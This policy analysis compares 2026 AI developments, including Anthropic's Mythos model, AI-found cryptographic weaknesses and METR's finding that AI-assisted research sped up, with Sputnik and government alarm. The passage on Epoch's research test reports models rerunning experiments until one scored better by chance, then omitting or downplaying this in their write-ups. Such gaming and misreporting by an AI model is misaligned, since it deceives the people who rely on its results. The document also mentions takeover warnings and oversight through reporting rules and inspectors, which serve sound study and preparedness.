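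On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, but it too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

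Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Owners use digital signatures to prove that coins are theirs, so anyone who could forge the signatures could steal the coins. The companies had not said whether Bitcoin's signature method was among the weak ones, and owners had no way to find out. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, but Bitcoin uses a different method. The announcement may not explain the whole fall, because AI shares had dropped the day before and investors may have been selling risky assets generally. The announcement came on a Saturday, when stock exchanges were closed, so investors could not yet respond by trading shares there.

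### Why some feats alarmed governments

The table scores the three kinds of demonstration on the features that helped make Sputnik alarming. The scores are judgements, from Washington's point of view.

| Feature | Mythos Preview | Mathematical proofs | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datable event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible to laypeople | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rival to attribute it to | No | No | No |
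| Evident military meaning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obvious remedy for the state | Partly | None needed | Yes |

Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses threatened things that particular officials have to protect. Bessent was responsible for the stability of the banks and the NSA for secret networks, so each had a reason to act immediately. An AI's proof about prime numbers doesn't threaten anything that an official is responsible for. It may still show that AI has become capable enough to be dangerous in other ways, but officials have to infer that, much as Americans in August 1957 had to infer what a Soviet missile test implied.

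Visibility seems to have mattered less than it did for Sputnik. The proofs were the easiest of the three for outsiders to check and caused the least alarm. Mythos was closed to the public, and the methods behind the cryptographic results were secret, but companies had briefed officials directly and agencies could run their own tests. This difference in access may also be why public opinion hardly changed across repeated polls while officials were holding calls around the clock.

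The table cannot establish what causes alarm, because it has so few cases and they were scored after the outcome was known. The cryptographic announcement was also only hours old on the evening of 5 December. The NSA's warning shows urgency, but a planned change of standards falls short of panic, and part of the plan already existed. Governments had long expected quantum computers to break older ciphers, and in May the news site Nextgov had reported on a draft executive order with deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption.

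### Alarm without a crash programme

Mythos surprised the administration, which had published a light-touch plan for AI legislation on 20 March and was debating compulsory approval by early May. Security specialists who already used AI to look for flaws were probably less surprised. Much of the surprise came from officials' lack of information. This fits the idea that beliefs lag behind the facts and weakens the claim that gradual progress keeps governments up to date.

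Much of the government sharply raised its estimate of the threat after 7 April, but the president largely did not, and there is only weak evidence that the public did. Of the events of 2026, Mythos comes closest to a Sputnik-like shock, though it still falls short.

No crash programme followed. The June order relied on existing funds, and the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, according to the Stimson Center. After Sputnik, by contrast, defence spending rose. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* describes a presidential memorandum that directed the agencies to adopt AI faster, but from a range of private suppliers. Adoption was still slow in places. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 10 June technology officials were complaining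 that the White House had not told them how to obtain and use Mythos.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was therefore right about the mood in Washington. No government project has followed yet, but he predicted one by 2027 or 2028.

### Whether a domestic company can be the rival

In some respects the administration treated Anthropic as a hostile power. Hegseth put the company in a category meant for security risks, and the government used export controls, which usually keep technology from foreign adversaries. A domestic company can therefore cause the same fear as a foreign rival.

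A domestic demonstration cannot easily make a government feel that the country has fallen behind. The United States had no satellite to match Sputnik, and it could not order the Soviet Union to bring Sputnik down. When Anthropic's models frightened officials, the government had them taken off the market almost at once and obtained the company's agreement to new conditions 18 days later. A state that can control the source of a threat has little reason to build a competing version, so a domestic demonstration is more likely to lead to supervision than to a race.

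Other countries saw the same events differently. When Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June, British hospitals, companies and researchers lost it too. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the cut-off a "wake-up call" and that politicians across Europe demanded models of their own. They saw a foreign threat, which lay more in Washington's power to withdraw the technology than in what the model could do.

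The European Commission published Europe's largest plan on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, so it was not a response to it. The plan aimed for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres and AI over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should race at all if its models were only a few percentage points behind.

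If a Chinese company had reached Mythos's level of ability first, the United States would have been in Europe's position. American officials would have had the same flaws to repair, but no power to withdraw the model and a much stronger reason to build their own. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, argued in April that the United States could safely hold models back only while China was several months behind. Epoch AI then estimated that China was about seven months behind.

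## Automated AI research as a possible trigger

Mythos alarmed officials because of what one model could do, but a change in the speed of progress could alarm them too. AI companies now rely on AI systems to do much of the work of building better ones, which is called the automation of AI research. If each generation of models sped up work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing acceleration of progress. Forecasts that extrapolated the old trend would then be wrong, even if the trend had been measured carefully.

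### How the loop would work

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better training method almost immediately, while new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

1. A company trains a model that can do research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which idea to try next.
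2. It runs many copies of the model, which enlarges its research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds better training methods and data.
4. The company uses these to build a better model, which can do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

Automation could greatly expand the AI research workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 in a research task lasting up to eight hours. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies. The estimate assumes models that match human experts, which current models do not, and that cost no more to run than today's.

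The main obstacle is that easy ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *c* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress slows even with AI doing all the research.

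Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress after full automation would go as follows.

| Doublings of *A* | Months since full automation | Speed compared with the start | Time needed for a year's progress at the original speed |
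|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 3 | 11 | 2.3 | 5 months |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 17 | 11 | 5 weeks |

Most of the acceleration comes late. Progress takes eleven months to slightly more than double in speed, but only about six more months to reach eleven times its original speed.

These numbers are shaky. In two of the three research areas, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when companies were adding computing power quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The formula cannot hold for long, since it implies that progress would become infinitely fast after about 19 months.

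The formula also leaves out computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, although companies can keep improving a model after its main training.

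Judgement could be another limit, because someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result is real. The feedback loop can run away only if AI gets good at that as well. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI makes coding ten times faster but changes nothing else. The researcher's work as a whole then goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would at most double its speed. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a limit of this kind in an analysis of Anthropic's researchers.

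### Less time to respond

A year of AI progress would take six months at double speed and about five weeks at tenfold speed. Governments would not automatically speed up, so AI would advance further between a first warning and their response. The table applies both speeds to three responses from 1957–58 and 2026.

| Response | Time it took | Progress in that time at double speed | Progress in that time at tenfold speed |
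|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on vetting models, after the Mythos announcement | 8 weeks | 16 weeks' worth | 1.5 years' worth |
| American chip rule, after Kimi K3 | 4 months | 8 months' worth | 3.3 years' worth |
| Law creating NASA, after Sputnik 1 | 10 months | 20 months' worth | 8 years' worth |

Tenfold speed would also make progress look more abrupt from outside. The largest gap between consecutive records among the thirteen on Epoch's index up to June 2026 was 6 points. At ten times the recent pace, the index would rise that much in about two weeks, so someone who checked it every month would see a large jump each time.

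### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal systems.

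METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
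| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It could also mean that Anthropic trains its models less narrowly for benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55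 × computing power^0.45. With computing power for experiments held constant, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double that speed. If computing power for experiments grew as fast as labour productivity, each would only need to double.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. Researchers' work is only one of the things that improve a model, so to double overall progress, they would have to speed up by much more than that. Better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because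 people estimate their own productivity badly. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May.

Anthropic's public figures also show AI doing a growing share of the company's work. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures the value of the work, and the 26% might include few of the difficult tasks.

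### A test of a complete research project

AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested this by asking models to match a recent human discovery, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

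Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's notes described this as fishing for better results, but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

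Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the paper even though they had probably seen it in training, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. This is only one task. Owen and Bye also think models would have scored far worse on it a year earlier.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because a company can speed up considerably if people choose the ideas and check the results while AI does most of the engineering. But Epoch's test calls into question whether the loop can continue without people. False write-ups make this harder, since someone has to check every result.

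### What forecasters expect

METR's report surprised people who follow AI professionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because employees of AI companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, went further and warned that AI systems could take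 over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two agree that their probabilities are not hugely different. A government that believed Erdil would still face about a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion producing such AI within about two years.

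### The threshold of 10 November

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold should be a good test of whether acceleration can cause a shock, because crossing it would be a dated event within a gradual change.

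| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has not yet made its research twice as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |
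| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay to its next model |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The first was about one model, and the second was about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The date is less precise than it looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version of the August report was less confident than the public one and called it plausible that the speed-up already exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have passed the company's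 early-warning threshold. The public may therefore have learned of the crossing almost four months late.

The clearest reaction from a public body came from the British Parliament and concerned METR's report more than the filing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other developers. Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. His committee can question companies and ministers but does not run the government.

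There is little sign that the filing caused new alarm in Washington. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which shows that some observers thought legislators should be doing more. The lack of visible alarm is hard to interpret because senior officials had been meeting almost daily about AI since June, and some may have known about the acceleration before investors did.

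The timing was also poor for attracting attention, because METR published two days after the midterm elections, on the day AI shares fell sharply. The finding still reached the national press. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported it that afternoon. Less than four weeks passed between the filing and 5 December. That is short compared with the ten months it took to pass the law that created NASA, but Sputnik had alarmed politicians within days.

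Senator Russell had been alarmed by Sputnik without being surprised. In November 2026 many forecasters were surprised, but governments showed little new alarm.

### Whether an explosion would go unseen

The filing lacked most of what made Sputnik frightening. It had a date, but it was only a sentence in a document for investors, with nothing for the public to see or hear. Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking METR's conclusion. The company is American, so Washington had no foreign rival to fear. A ratio of two has no obvious military meaning, and readers had to work out for themselves what faster research might produce.

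A later stage might be harder to miss, because unreleased models would be much further ahead of public ones. If AI progressed at ten times the recent rate, a company would gain 35 points on Epoch's index in three months of secrecy, more than the best public score rose between September 2024 and June 2026. If the company then released the model, or an employee revealed it, officials would see several years of expected progress at once.

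Governments would probably notice a product of faster AI research before they noticed that research had sped up. Faster research could bring abilities like those of Mythos at shorter intervals, and each could frighten the officials responsible for banks, networks or public health. On this view, automated research is more a source of triggers than a trigger itself, and the quiet response in November is weak evidence of how governments would react to what it produces.

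Foreign governments have more reason to react to the speed-up alone. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten to act first. The Chinese government could therefore react to an announcement much as Americans did to Sputnik, even if it seemed like a technicality in Washington.

Even an alarmed American government might have little use for a crash programme. AI companies are already spending more, as a share of the economy, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Public money could add to that, but a government worried that AI was improving too fast to control would have more reason to supervise or slow the work.

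### Detecting an explosion and preparing for one

Companies hold the evidence, and most proposals start from that fact. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their training methods improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help settle whether computing power limits the loop. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or do not specify what to measure.

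Governments could also place inspectors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations. This would avoid the dispute over METR's report, since inspectors can read confidential evidence without publishing it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed similar inspectors in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, along with regular interviews with AI companies' employees and a hotline staffed by people who understand the danger.

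Wasil and colleagues illustrated the need with a hypothetical scenario. One generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. Several employees are worried but do not know whom to tell. Officials have heard of intelligence explosions but consider other threats more urgent. Two years after the paper appeared, METR's estimate puts Anthropic near the first stage of this scenario.

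Earlier warning is of little use to a government unless it has already decided how to respond. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend written plans, with defined triggers for activating them, and regular drills. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games and advance preparation to pause particular research workloads in data centres. With a plan ready, officials could act within days of a warning, which matters far more if progress is ten times as fast as it is now.

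Choosing the trigger is difficult. Whether a rule set at a twofold speedup would have taken effect in November depends on the method of analysis, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A higher trigger would give fewer false alarms but leave less time to respond. Using several indicators would help, as would letting an outside body decide when the threshold has been reached, because a company that judges this itself can delay the announcement or time it to suit its own interests.

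The most ambitious proposals would directly limit the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or allowing further development only after a company has adequate safeguards. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except a favoured one. Any country that imposed a limit alone would worry about rivals that did not, so Chan and colleagues recommend working out in advance how to verify international agreements.

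On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next model to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for AI rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial". When AI progress moves at double speed, six weeks is equivalent to three months at the old rate, and at tenfold speed it would be equivalent to more than a year.
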